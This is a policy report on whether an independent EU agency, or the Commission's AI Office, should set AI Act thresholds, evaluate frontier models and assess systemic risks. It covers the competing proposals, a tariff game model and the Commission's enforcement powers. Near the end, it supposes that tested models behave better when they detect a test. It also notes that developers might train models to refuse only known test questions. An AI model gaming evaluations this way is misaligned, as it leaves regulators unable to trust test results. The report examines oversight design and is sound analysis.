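# Should an Independent AI Agency Set Thresholds, Test Frontier Models and Assess Large-Scale Risks?

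## The question, the three tasks and the bodies that could do them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in the European Union in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, so somebody has to decide which models count as the most capable, test them, and watch for dangers that arise from many models at once. Since the Act was a draft, lawmakers and researchers have disagreed about whether an independent agency or part of the executive should do these three tasks.

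In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed leaving most enforcement of the AI Act to national authorities, with a board to coordinate them, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*. Parliament voted for a different design on 14 June 2023, by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Its text, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, called for an AI Office that would be "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political deal on the Act that December. Within seven weeks the Commission had founded an AI Office, but not as the independent body Parliament had voted for. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024)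 made it part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, one of the Commission's own departments, and subject to that department's annual management plan.

The Act leaves the question open but requires the Commission to review it. Under *Article 112*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, the Commission must evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. It must report by 2 August 2029 on "the possible need for a Union agency", and return to the subject by August 2031. The Commission will therefore be the first to judge whether one of its own departments should be replaced by an outside body, though its reports go to Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

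Researchers are already discussing the question ahead of 2029. In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, Pavlidis asks whether the Union still needs a stronger supranational body now that the AI Office exists. In *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), the think tank Bruegel recommended an independent agency for the EU's online platform rules but found that one may not suit the AI Act for now. Six months later, Zenner and Koomen's *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026) proposed an agency that would cover AI as well. Zenner runs the office of a member of the European Parliament and Koomen is an independent analyst, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026).

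### Three different tasks

Overseeing AI involves at least three tasks: setting thresholds, testing frontier models and assessing large-scale risks. Much of the debate treats these as one job, but they place different demands on the bodies that do them.

Setting a threshold means drawing the line above which a model or its developer takes on extra duties. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer) counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Systemic risk is the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm across the Union that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Even before any model is tested, raising or lowering the number changes how many companies must evaluate their models and assess their risks. Because a threshold is a rule, the body that sets it needs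 legal authority to bind companies.

Evaluating a model means testing, in a structured way, what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. To find out whether a model could help an attacker break into a company's computers, for example, testers might build an isolated copy of a company network, give the model the tools an intruder would have, and count how many stages of the break-in it completes without help. They would then switch on the developer's safeguards, try to get around them with prompts, and count again. The result applies only to that model, on that date, with those tools. Legal authority may help testers get access, but the work depends on skilled staff and enough computing power.

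A large-scale risk assessment is a study of the dangers that many models and their uses together pose to society. For example, a dozen chatbots might each pass a test for political manipulation, but they could still harm an election if most voters asked one of them for advice and all twelve leaned the same way. An assessor would need figures on who uses which model and for what, and some idea of how campaigns and newspapers were responding, none of which can come from testing a single model. Parliament's 2023 text contained a similar task, an annual report on how developers were building and spreading these models and how people were using them. Such a report is not binding, and it is worth having only if readers believe it and the government that paid for it cannot quietly shelve it.

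Enforcement, meaning investigations, orders and fines, is separate from the three tasks, though it draws on thresholds and test results. Reformers do not always want to give all these powers to a new agency. Under Zenner and Koomen's plan, the agency would investigate and fine developers, while the Commission would keep the first task, deciding which general-purpose models trigger the systemic-risk duties.

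### Legal personality is not independence

Parliament asked for a body that was independent and had legal personality. These are different properties, though they often appear together in this debate.

The AI Office has no legal personality, which means it cannot own property, hire people, sign contracts, sue or be sued in its own name. The Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission, and its references to the AI Office mean the Commission, according to the definition that accompanies artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 162*. A developer that challenges one of the office's decisions in court is therefore in dispute with the Commission. Despite its name, the office is also not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, according to a footnote to its founding decision.

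A body's independence depends on who can influence its decisions. Some EU bodies have legal personality but very little independence, and the clearest examples are the executive agencies, which manage spending programmes. Each has legal personality and, in every member state, the fullest legal capacity that national law allows, under the regulation that EU Monitor reproduces. Yet the Commission appoints the director for a renewable four-year term, according to the EUR-Lex summary of the regulation, and remains responsible for the programmes it hands over, according to the preamble on EUR-Lex. Executive agencies also have no power to enforce rules against private companies. Zenner and Koomen want to turn one of them, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, into their new enforcement body, and they accept that this would require a new founding law even though the agency already has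 legal personality.

A body can also be part of a larger institution and still work independently. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, belongs to the Commission and answers to a commissioner, but has independent status when it investigates, according to its *Organisation and management* page. A supervisory committee of five outside experts monitors its investigative work to protect that status. To strengthen OLAF's independence, lawmakers kept it inside the Commission but replaced the director-general's five-year term, renewable once, with a single seven-year term, according to the European Parliament's summary of the reform. A director-general who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the people who make appointments.

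OLAF shows that a government can protect a department's judgement without founding a new agency. But few foreign governments threaten tariffs over OLAF's investigations into misuse of EU money, so its example does not establish whether the same protection would hold for AI, where such threats could be more likely.

### What independence is made of

Since independence comes in parts, a body can have some and lack others.

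The rules for appointing and removing the head of a body matter because the head usually decides its hardest cases. Zenner and Koomen propose that the Commission nominate their agency's chair, Parliament examine the nominee and the Council make the appointment, so that no single institution controls the choice. They would bar anyone who holds a political mandate or a senior Commission post. The chair would serve five years, renewable once, and could lose the job only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the post. The decision that founded the AI Office gives its head no comparable protection.

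Funding also affects independence, because a body that must ask for its budget every year from people its decisions may displease has reason to be cautious. The AI Office draws its officials from its parent department and meets its running costs from Digital Europe, an EU funding programme that also exists to promote the technology. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, added a sentence to the Act that entitles the office to "adequate resources". The sentence specifies no amount and does not change the annual budget procedure. Zenner and Koomen would instead give their agency protected budget lines and let it charge fees to the companies it supervises.

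An office that cannot recruit its own specialists has to borrow them from elsewhere, and outside advisers may have worked for the companies under examination. Zenner and Koomen would require advisers to list their current and past commercial ties on a public "standing register" and to wait before advising on a former client. Industry fees and experts both add capacity, but both need rules of this kind if the body is to stay independent of companies as well as politicians.

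Lawyers tend to spell out freedom from instructions more explicitly than the other parts of independence. Under Parliament's 2023 text, the AI Office's executive director could "neither seek nor take instructions from any government or from any other body". The power to publish gets less attention, but it may be the most important part for risk assessment. The Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish certain enforcement decisions about AI systems, with the company's name and any penalty. It does not require the office to publish the results of model evaluations or a worrying study of risks across the industry.

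All of these are forms of formal independence, meaning protection written into law. Actual independence is how free decisions are from outside pressure, and the two can differ. Zenner and Koomen point to Ireland, which appointed a former Meta lobbyist as Data Protection Commissioner, a post that EU law requires to be independent.

### Who does what under the AI Act

The EU AI Act divides supervision according to whether the technology is a model or an AI system. A model is the underlying technology, and an AI system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole Union. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could engage with developers only informally until 2 August 2026, but can compel them since that date. The European Commission's *European AI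 Office* page lists more than 125 staff in six units, including one for AI safety and one for AI in health and life science.

National authorities supervise most AI systems. Each member state must have a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the private "notified bodies" that assess some high-risk systems before sale. Spain created a central AI agency, while Finland spreads the work across existing sector regulators, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. The Digital Omnibus has since moved supervision of some systems to the AI Office, chiefly those whose maker also built the underlying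 model and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

Two further bodies give advice but cannot order companies to do anything. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps national authorities act consistently. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts, selected by the Commission, who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

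### Four arrangements

A standalone agency is a public body that lawmakers create outside any ministry or the Commission, with its own legal personality, budget, staff and head. The EU already has some with powers over companies. Its securities regulator, ESMA, directly supervises credit rating agencies and can fine them, and its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, AMLA, will supervise 40 large financial groups, as Bruegel notes.

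An office inside the executive is part of a ministry, or of the Commission in the EU, and works under its political leadership.

National authorities apply common rules each on its own territory and coordinate through a board.

Specialist institutes and accredited private evaluators do technical work, but someone else makes the binding decisions. The institutes usually receive public money, and the evaluators work under rules set by a public authority.

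These can combine. For example, the Digital Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before sale, but the Commission must have notified bodies carry out the checks, and the company that made the system pays them. In the table, the entries for the standalone agency come from Parliament's 2023 text, and those for the office inside the executive come from current EU law. "Delegated act" in the table means a rule by which the Commission amends non-essential parts of a law.

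| Arrangement | Setting a threshold | Evaluating a model | Assessing large-scale risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone agency | Issues guidelines on what counts as a large training run | Develops benchmarks jointly with European benchmarking authorities | Publishes an annual report with policy options |
| Office inside the executive | Commission changes the line by delegated act, unless Parliament or Council objects | AI Office runs evaluations and can demand information | AI Office monitors unforeseen risks and responds to the Scientific Panel's alerts |
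| National authorities | No direct role for general-purpose models; governments can object in the Council | Check most AI systems, but not the models beneath them | Pool expertise through the AI Board |
| Specialist institutes and accredited evaluators | Advise on where the line should fall | Carry out tests for a regulator or a developer | Supply research and warnings |

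## The case for a standalone agency

The AI Office began as a proposal by Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act. In November 2022 they circulated amendments that would have replaced the coordinating board in the Commission's draft with an office with its own legal personality, funding and staff. PYMNTS, summarising a report by the news site Euractiv, described the proposed office as only slightly less than a full EU agency.

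Most of the office's work would have been to help others, by training national officials, giving opinions on technical standards and reporting each year on how the Act was working. Its one binding power would have been to settle serious disagreements between national authorities over which of them was responsible for a case, and it would have had three months to decide.

Conservative members had objected to the cost of earlier ideas for an AI agency. By the time Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, the office had lost its power to settle disputes and could only mediate them.

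### What Parliament's AI Office could have done

The European Parliament's text gave the office nineteen tasks, a few of which concerned "foundation models", the term then used for general-purpose models. The office would have issued and updated guidelines on how much training counts as a "large training run", and kept a record of the large runs it knew about. Such guidelines do not bind companies, and the clause covering these duties set no numerical threshold and gave the office no power to make developers report their training runs.

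The office would have monitored mainly by holding regular meetings with developers about whether their models complied with the Act. National authorities could have attended. The office would also have published the annual report on how foundation models were developing and spreading, with policy options, and a separate report on the Act itself, including a review of serious incidents.

National authorities would have enforced the rules. An authority that suspected a breach likely to affect at least 45 million people in more than one member state could have asked the others for a joint investigation. The office would have coordinated it, but the national authorities would have kept the powers to investigate. They would also have kept the power to demand access to a trained model, but only for high-risk AI systems and only after other ways of checking them had failed. Fines would also have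 been imposed nationally, and for most breaches involving a foundation model they could have reached €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

Parliament's AI Office would have advised and coordinated, but it could not have enforced the Act against a developer. One clause does have the office "decide" whether a national measure is justified when an AI system complies with the Act but still poses a serious risk. The next paragraph calls this the Commission's decision, so the wording was probably a drafting slip. The Commission also decides in the similar procedure for disputes between national authorities.

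The office would also have been more independent of the Commission than of the member states. Each national authority would have had one vote on the management board, while the Commission would have had a seat but no vote. The board could have appointed and dismissed the executive director under rules it wrote. Because national regulators would have run the office, it might have found it awkward to criticise one of them for doing too little.

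The Commission's current office therefore has much more power over general-purpose models than Parliament's independent version would have had, and the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Parliament seems to have seen its version as a first step. Its text required the Commission to assess after two years whether to "upgrade" the office, and after five years whether the Union needed an agency. The Act keeps the five-year clause as an assessment due by August 2031, two years after the Commission must first report on the possible need for an agency. People who want a strong agency now can cite Parliament's 2023 vote as support for independence, but only as weak support for moving enforcement powers to an independent body.

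### From coordination to enforcement

One of the earliest arguments for an agency came from DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies. Its paper *The case for an EU AI Agency* welcomed the rapporteurs' plan because AI was advancing quickly and was hard to understand from outside. A central body of experts from the member states could issue binding decisions on technical standards and on sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies try out new products. It could also train national authorities and help small firms understand the rules and find funding. Sixty companies and business associations had signed DIGITAL SME's earlier open letter, which asked for a wider mandate for the planned board.

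DIGITAL SME also wanted the agency to align private developers with the EU's strategic goals. More recent supporters want almost the opposite, because they think those goals already influence enforcement too much.

One of these is CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) suggested a European Digital Agency that could take over the Commission's direct enforcement of EU digital laws such as the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content online. *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (Meyers, de Streel and Manganelli, 2026) repeated the recommendation in a book about economic growth. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) renamed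 the body the European Digital Enforcement Agency and added the AI Act to the laws it could enforce.

CERRE models its proposed digital agency on eurozone banking, where the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks through joint teams with national supervisors. The agency would likewise supervise the large cross-border companies. National regulators would handle complaints and could continue to supervise the smaller firms.

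Some of the companies the agency would supervise are members of CERRE. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the 2026 paper, and Amazon, Qualcomm and the Irish and Greek telecoms regulators did the same for the book. CERRE states that its members bear no responsibility for the contents. Zenner and Koomen, who have a rival plan, mention the membership in a footnote. The membership is a reason to look closely at how much influence CERRE's design gives the supervised companies, but it does not make CERRE's argument wrong, and a company that answers to several authorities may sincerely prefer one.

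Zenner and Koomen have the most detailed plan. Their Digital Enforcement Agency could open investigations on its own initiative, inspect premises, interview people, audit companies and impose fines. It would cover the AI Act and the two platform laws, plus some data protection cases in which the Commission had formally found that national enforcement had broken down. They expect it to start with 20 to 24 companies, 10 to 14 of them under its unit for general-purpose models and data.

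The plan is ambitious about enforcement but gives the agency only part of the three tasks. The Commission would still set thresholds. For large-scale risks, the agency would publish a yearly assessment of emerging technological dangers. The plan includes little about testing frontier models beyond a suggestion that the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research unit that helps enforce the Digital Services Act, could supply technical knowledge.

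### The argument in four premises

These proposals differ in scope, but between them their supporters rely on four premises:

1. Political exposure biases enforcement. An enforcer that also negotiates trade deals and needs governments' votes will sometimes be too soft on a company, or too hard.
2. A separate body reduces this bias, because the politicians under pressure can no longer control its decisions.
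3. Pooled expertise beats 27 small national teams.
4. A single body gives companies more legal certainty.

Premises 3 and 4 support a central enforcer, which the EU already has for general-purpose models in the Commission's AI Office. Only premises 1 and 2 give a reason to move the work outside the Commission, so the case for a standalone agency depends mostly on them. This report later covers the evidence on whether independence improves enforcement. It also covers the case for national authorities and who can test models, which both bear on premise 3. Premise 4 depends partly on how much the law lets an agency decide.

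### Political pressure on the Commission

The Commission proposes laws, enforces some of them, evaluates the results and negotiates with foreign governments. Zenner and Koomen argue that these roles conflict. In 2025, after the United States threatened tariffs, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act. They write that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally delayed a fine against Google that the competition department had prepared. More than thirty civil society organisations called this a capitulation to American pressure.

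Bruegel lists some older cases in which the Commission backed down. The Commission suspended work on an EU digital levy in 2021 under threat of tariffs, and in 2024 it dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services. These are weaker evidence for an agency than the Apple, Meta and Google cases, because they were decisions about what the rules should be, which the Commission would still make if another body enforced them.

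None of these cases concerns the AI Act, under which the Commission could not compel developers to do anything until August 2026. Bruegel conceded in March 2026 that there was no evidence so far that the Commission had enforced the AI Act or the two platform laws incorrectly. It added that such evidence is hard to find because under-enforcement is mostly inaction. An outsider without access to the file cannot easily show that the Commission should have opened an investigation.

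Pressure also comes from inside the EU. The Commission needs member states' votes to pass laws and budgets, which gives it a reason to treat leniently the companies those states want to protect. This could affect AI supervision, since Zenner and Koomen expect the agency they propose to supervise the French developer Mistral, among others. They also report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025.

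The bias could also make enforcement too harsh. Bruegel worries that the Commission might punish American companies in the mistaken belief that this would make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. A vague concept such as systemic risk gives the Commission the discretion to do so.

CERRE points out that EU law often requires national regulators to be independent of politicians as well as of the companies they regulate, but does not give the same protection when the Commission acts as a regulator. In 2022 the EU's justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, said that data protection rules need an independent enforcer, so the Commission could not have the powers there that it has over platforms. No such requirement applies to general-purpose AI models. EU lawmakers therefore treat independence as essential in some fields and optional in others, but this does not establish whether it should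 be essential for AI.

### Why a separate body might resist better

The main argument for premise 2 is that if the Commission cannot stop an investigation, a foreign government gains nothing by threatening the Commission. Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) calls this "burning the bridge", after an army that destroys its own line of retreat to show the enemy it will fight.

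Bruegel later set the argument out as a simple game. The EU decides whether to enforce a digital rule against an American company, and the United States decides whether to impose a tariff. Enforcement is worth B to the EU and costs the United States L. A tariff starts a trade war, which costs the EU D(EU) and the United States D(US). The model assumes that B > L > 0 and D(EU) > B, so a trade war would cost the EU more than it gains from enforcement. In each cell of the table, the EU's result comes first.

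| | US imposes a tariff | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | B − D(EU), −L − D(US) | B, −L |
| EU does not enforce | −D(EU), −D(US) | 0, 0 |

Without threats, the EU enforces and the United States imposes no tariff, because each does better that way regardless of what the other does.

Now suppose the United States credibly threatens a tariff whenever the EU enforces. The EU then has to choose between B − D(EU), which is negative, and zero, so it gives way. With made-up numbers, let B be 3, L be 2, D(EU) be 5 and D(US) be 4. Enforcing would leave the EU at −2, and giving way at 0.

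An independent agency removes the option of giving way to a tariff threat. Enforcement goes ahead whether or not the United States imposes the tariff, so its payoff is −6 with the tariff and −2 without it. Because the tariff lowers its own payoff by 4 without stopping enforcement, the United States should eventually drop the threat.

The weak point in this argument is the phrase "in time". If the United States carries out its threat, the EU ends up at −2, which is worse than if it had given way. Creating an agency is therefore a bet that Washington will tire of paying for a tariff that achieves nothing. Bruegel expects it to, calling long-term retaliation unsustainable. But a government might keep a tariff because it is popular at home, or to make its next threat credible to other countries, and the model leaves out both motives.

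The model also depends on the EU no longer being able to give way. Under the plans of Bruegel and of Zenner and Koomen, the Commission could still decide which companies or models the strictest rules cover, and lawmakers could still amend the rules. A foreign government that could no longer stop an investigation might press for a narrower law instead. The agency would usefully make it harder to trade away a single case, but it would not protect the whole system from foreign pressure.

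In January 2026 the US State Department threatened the United Kingdom with retaliation after Ofcom, the country's independent communications regulator, began investigating the social network X. According to Bruegel, the threat was empty because the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations or fines. Ofcom's independence did not prevent the threat, though. A better test of the theory that independence protects regulators from such pressure would be whether Ofcom finished the case as it would have without the threat.

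Even Bruegel does not think this argument justifies an AI agency yet. In 2025 it recommended a digital authority in general terms, but by March 2026 it wanted one only for the Digital Services Act. It argued that the AI rules are still changing and that the Commission needs its enforcement experts close by when it redrafts them. Zenner and Koomen reply that their agency would start only during the EU's 2028–2034 budget, when the AI rules it enforced would already be two years old. This only partly answers the objection, because a law can keep changing after it comes into force. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, weeks before the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began.

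### Expertise and legal certainty

One reasonable, though limited, argument for a standalone agency is that it would pool expertise. Testing a frontier model takes skills that too few people have for each of the 27 member states to hire its own experts. Zenner and Koomen say that most member states lack the expertise to supervise the AI Act. They also point to data protection, where national authorities enforce the same law very unevenly. In 2024 the German authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. The number of fines is a rough measure, since countries differ in size and in how many companies they host, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such wide gaps.

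For general-purpose models, though, the EU has already pooled its experts in the AI Office, and most of the proposed agency's staff would come from the Commission's own enforcement teams. Moving them to a new agency would not make them more expert. It could, however, connect the oversight of AI, platforms and data more closely. A service such as TikTok's recommendation system has to comply with at least four EU laws, each with its own supervisors. Zenner and Koomen report that the AI Office and the platform teams have struggled to work together on shared problems such as deepfakes, even though they are all part of the Commission. Their agency would organise its staff by type of problem rather than by law. But the Commission could reorganise its own teams in the same way, so this too is a weak reason for moving the work to a separate agency.

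CERRE describes the legal uncertainty companies face now. More than 270 authorities deal with the digital sector across the EU. Two laws can have competing aims without formally conflicting, so a company does not know which balance a regulator will accept. It may also face two investigations into similar facts, with different outcomes. One agency responsible for several laws could settle such questions once. Zenner and Koomen even hope that large technology companies will come to prefer a strict but predictable agency to a Commission whose decisions depend partly on trade talks.

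Small companies would gain less, because both modern plans focus on the largest firms and national authorities would still supervise most of the AI products that small companies make. DIGITAL SME hoped for an agency that would advise small firms and help them find investment, but Zenner and Koomen propose a different kind of agency. Large developers would also still face some uncertainty, because they would deal with the Commission over whether the strictest rules apply to them and with the agency over whether they had broken those rules.

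### How the agency would be governed

Supporters of an agency have to show that it would be independent in practice and that somebody could still correct its mistakes. The table compares their designs with Parliament's 2023 text.

| | Parliament's AI Office | Zenner and Koomen's agency | CERRE's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the main decisions | Board of national authorities | Executive board of full-time members | Small executive board, with a management board of national regulators' heads |
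| Who appoints them | Each national authority sends a representative | Council, from a Commission shortlist, with Parliament's approval | Member states, with Parliament's confirmation |
| Power to investigate and fine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Money | "Adequately funded", with no source named | Protected budget lines and company fees | "Sufficient" resources, with no source named |
| Appeals | National courts review national decisions | Board of Appeal, then the EU courts | Board of Appeal, then the Court of Justice |

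Zenner and Koomen copy much of their design from AMLA, the anti-money-laundering authority. The executive board would have a chair and five other full-time members, no two from the same member state. A Commission representative would attend without a vote. The board would decide whether a company had broken the law and set the fine. It would also appoint an executive director to run the agency from day to day. Candidates for chair would need at least six years in a national leadership post related to law enforcement, and Commission officials ranked head of unit or above would be barred.

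The appointment process has two weaknesses. The paper says in one place that Parliament would approve the candidate and in another that it would scrutinise the candidate, and only approval would clearly give it a veto. The chair could also serve a second term, unlike the head of the anti-fraud office OLAF, and would need the Commission to shortlist them again to get it.

The largest online platforms already pay the Commission a fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income for supervision under the Digital Services Act. Zenner and Koomen would send that money to the agency instead. The AI Act has no such fee for developers of general-purpose models, so lawmakers would have to create one.

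Zenner and Koomen also want legal deadlines for each stage of a case. If the agency missed one, it would have to notify an independent oversight board, and after a further delay the Board of Appeal could set a binding date. This would help with slow investigations but would do less about delays in court. Zenner and Koomen complain that Google's appeals kept a competition case going for more than seven years after the Commission's decision, and a Board of Appeal would add another stage before a case reached the courts. To shorten the court proceedings, they propose a specialist digital chamber in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts.

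The proposed rules on outside experts include a public register of commercial ties, a waiting period and a complaints process. Anyone with a well-founded complaint about a conflict of interest could get a hearing before the oversight board, and could go to the Board of Appeal if the oversight board rejected the complaint. Such rules matter most where a regulator depends on outsiders for technical knowledge. The drawback in AI is that many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, so a long waiting period would keep them away from cases where the agency needed them.

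CERRE handles outside influence differently. The heads of national regulators would sit on the agency's management board in a personal capacity, independently of their own authorities. A separate committee would represent the companies under supervision, their competitors and their users. Giving Apple or Microsoft a formal role is less worrying if smaller rivals and consumers have one too, but large companies can usually send more people and better-prepared papers. CERRE says the committee should be balanced but does not say how the agency would choose the members or whether it would have to publish their advice.

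CERRE also warns against too much distance from politics. It argues that enforcement always involves some policy choices, so elected politicians need an open channel for telling the agency their general priorities, while staying out of individual cases. That distinction is harder to maintain in practice. If only one large chatbot company has a known problem with child safety, telling the agency to "give priority to child safety" is close to giving it an instruction about a case.

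Zenner and Koomen would rely on parliamentary hearings, the oversight board and the courts to hold their proposed agency to account. They admit that these checks do not fully resolve the tension between strong enforcement powers and limited political control. In the long term, they propose changing the EU treaties, a change that all 27 member states would have to agree to and ratify.

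## The case for keeping the work inside the Commission

Supporters of keeping the work inside the Commission think it is too early to move it. The AI Office had held its enforcement powers for one month when Zenner and Koomen published their plan for an agency in September 2026. Bruegel is one of these supporters, even though it wants an independent agency for the EU's online platform rules.

The Commission could set up the AI Office quickly, whereas an independent agency would have needed its own founding law. The European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) concerned the organisation of its own departments, so Parliament and the Council had no vote on it. The decision took effect on 21 February 2024, months before the AI Act became law, which gave officials time to prepare.

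Besides enforcing the Act, the office must, under the decision, support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and help make the EU economy more competitive. When the Commission presented the office in May 2024, it had five units, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. One worked on consistent regulation and another on safety and systemic risks. The other three promoted AI rather than supervising it, by supporting research, socially useful applications such as cancer diagnosis, and innovation policy.

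This mixture is useful in practice because officials who fund research and talk to start-ups hear early what developers are building. But it also gives the office two aims that can conflict. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare AI system that handles sensitive personal data. The AI Office might stress the system's innovation, while the EU's data protection board might insist on strict compliance with privacy law.

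### From a request for information to a recall

The Commission's powers over model developers escalate. Suppose researchers report that a new model can plan attacks on power grids.

The Commission would probably begin by requesting information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can demand the documents that the Act requires the developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a request. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work. Each request must give a deadline and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

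The AI Office can then test the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so to check compliance when the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The office must first consult the AI Board. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access to the model, including its source code.

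*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted thirteen days before the enforcement powers began, sets out how much access this can include. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did. In the power-grid example, this would stop the developer from reading the test questions and training the model to refuse only those.

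If the results are bad, the Commission can request changes under *Article 93* of the AI Act, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate", even though it is a harsher step.

A developer may also offer commitments during the dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and declare the matter closed. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

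The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster in emergencies. If a first look at the evidence suggests a breach and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion by Lawfare's estimate. The same ceiling applies to breaking the Act's rules, misleading the Commission, refusing it access and ignoring a measure it requested. Lawfare describes a lower ceiling of 1% for developers that withhold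 information or access, but *Article 101* has no such tier.

Before fining a developer, the Commission has to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

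### Who decides

Formally, the Commission makes every binding decision. Novelli and colleagues explain that the AI Office prepares decisions and gives advice. Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office but remains free to organise its own departments, so a future Commission could merge the office with another team or change who runs it.

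Article 92 names the AI Office as the body that may evaluate models, but the office is legally a function of the Commission, so the implementing regulation describes evaluation as one of the Commission's powers.

The distinction may matter little in routine cases, since the office's staff will do most of the work and their superiors will usually accept their advice. It matters in hard cases because the commissioners are also responsible for trade, industry and relations with member states. Euronews cites 2025 media reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had lobbied to delay a penalty against Google.

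Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the commissioners followed the office's advice. Novelli and colleagues warn that the office's opaque support for the Commission could hide the reasons for some decisions and make those decisions harder to appeal. They therefore think it crucial to document and disclose what the office contributed. Under the implementing regulation, even a developer facing a fine has no right to see the Commission's internal documents. If the office recommended withdrawing a model and the commissioners settled for weaker commitments, the public might never learn of the disagreement.

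There is still a reasonable case for letting politicians decide. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use at work would affect the whole economy, unlike most product recalls. The European Parliament can force the Commission to resign through a vote of censure, whereas an agency's board would answer to Parliament mainly in hearings. But censure removes every commissioner, so it is poorly suited to punishing one bad decision about a model.

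### Rules that are still changing

Bruegel's main reason for leaving AI enforcement with the Commission is that the law is still changing. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added them in a hurry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three years later, the Commission proposed amending the Act before all of it applied. It said that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems with putting the Act into practice, and that it wanted to keep learning because the technology was moving fast.

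When rules change this often, the people drafting them need to learn from the people applying them. Suppose the AI Office's testers discover that several models behave better when they detect a test. At present the testers can explain the problem to colleagues drafting the next guidelines or amendment, and can check whether the new wording would solve it. The office already helps shape the Commission's legislative proposals on AI, and Bruegel expects their quality to fall significantly if the Commission loses its technical experts.

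Bruegel also sees a risk that a separate agency might have little say in new rules, which enforcement teams inside the Commission usually help to write. The agency could gain independence over its cases but lose influence over legislation, which can affect a market more than any single case.

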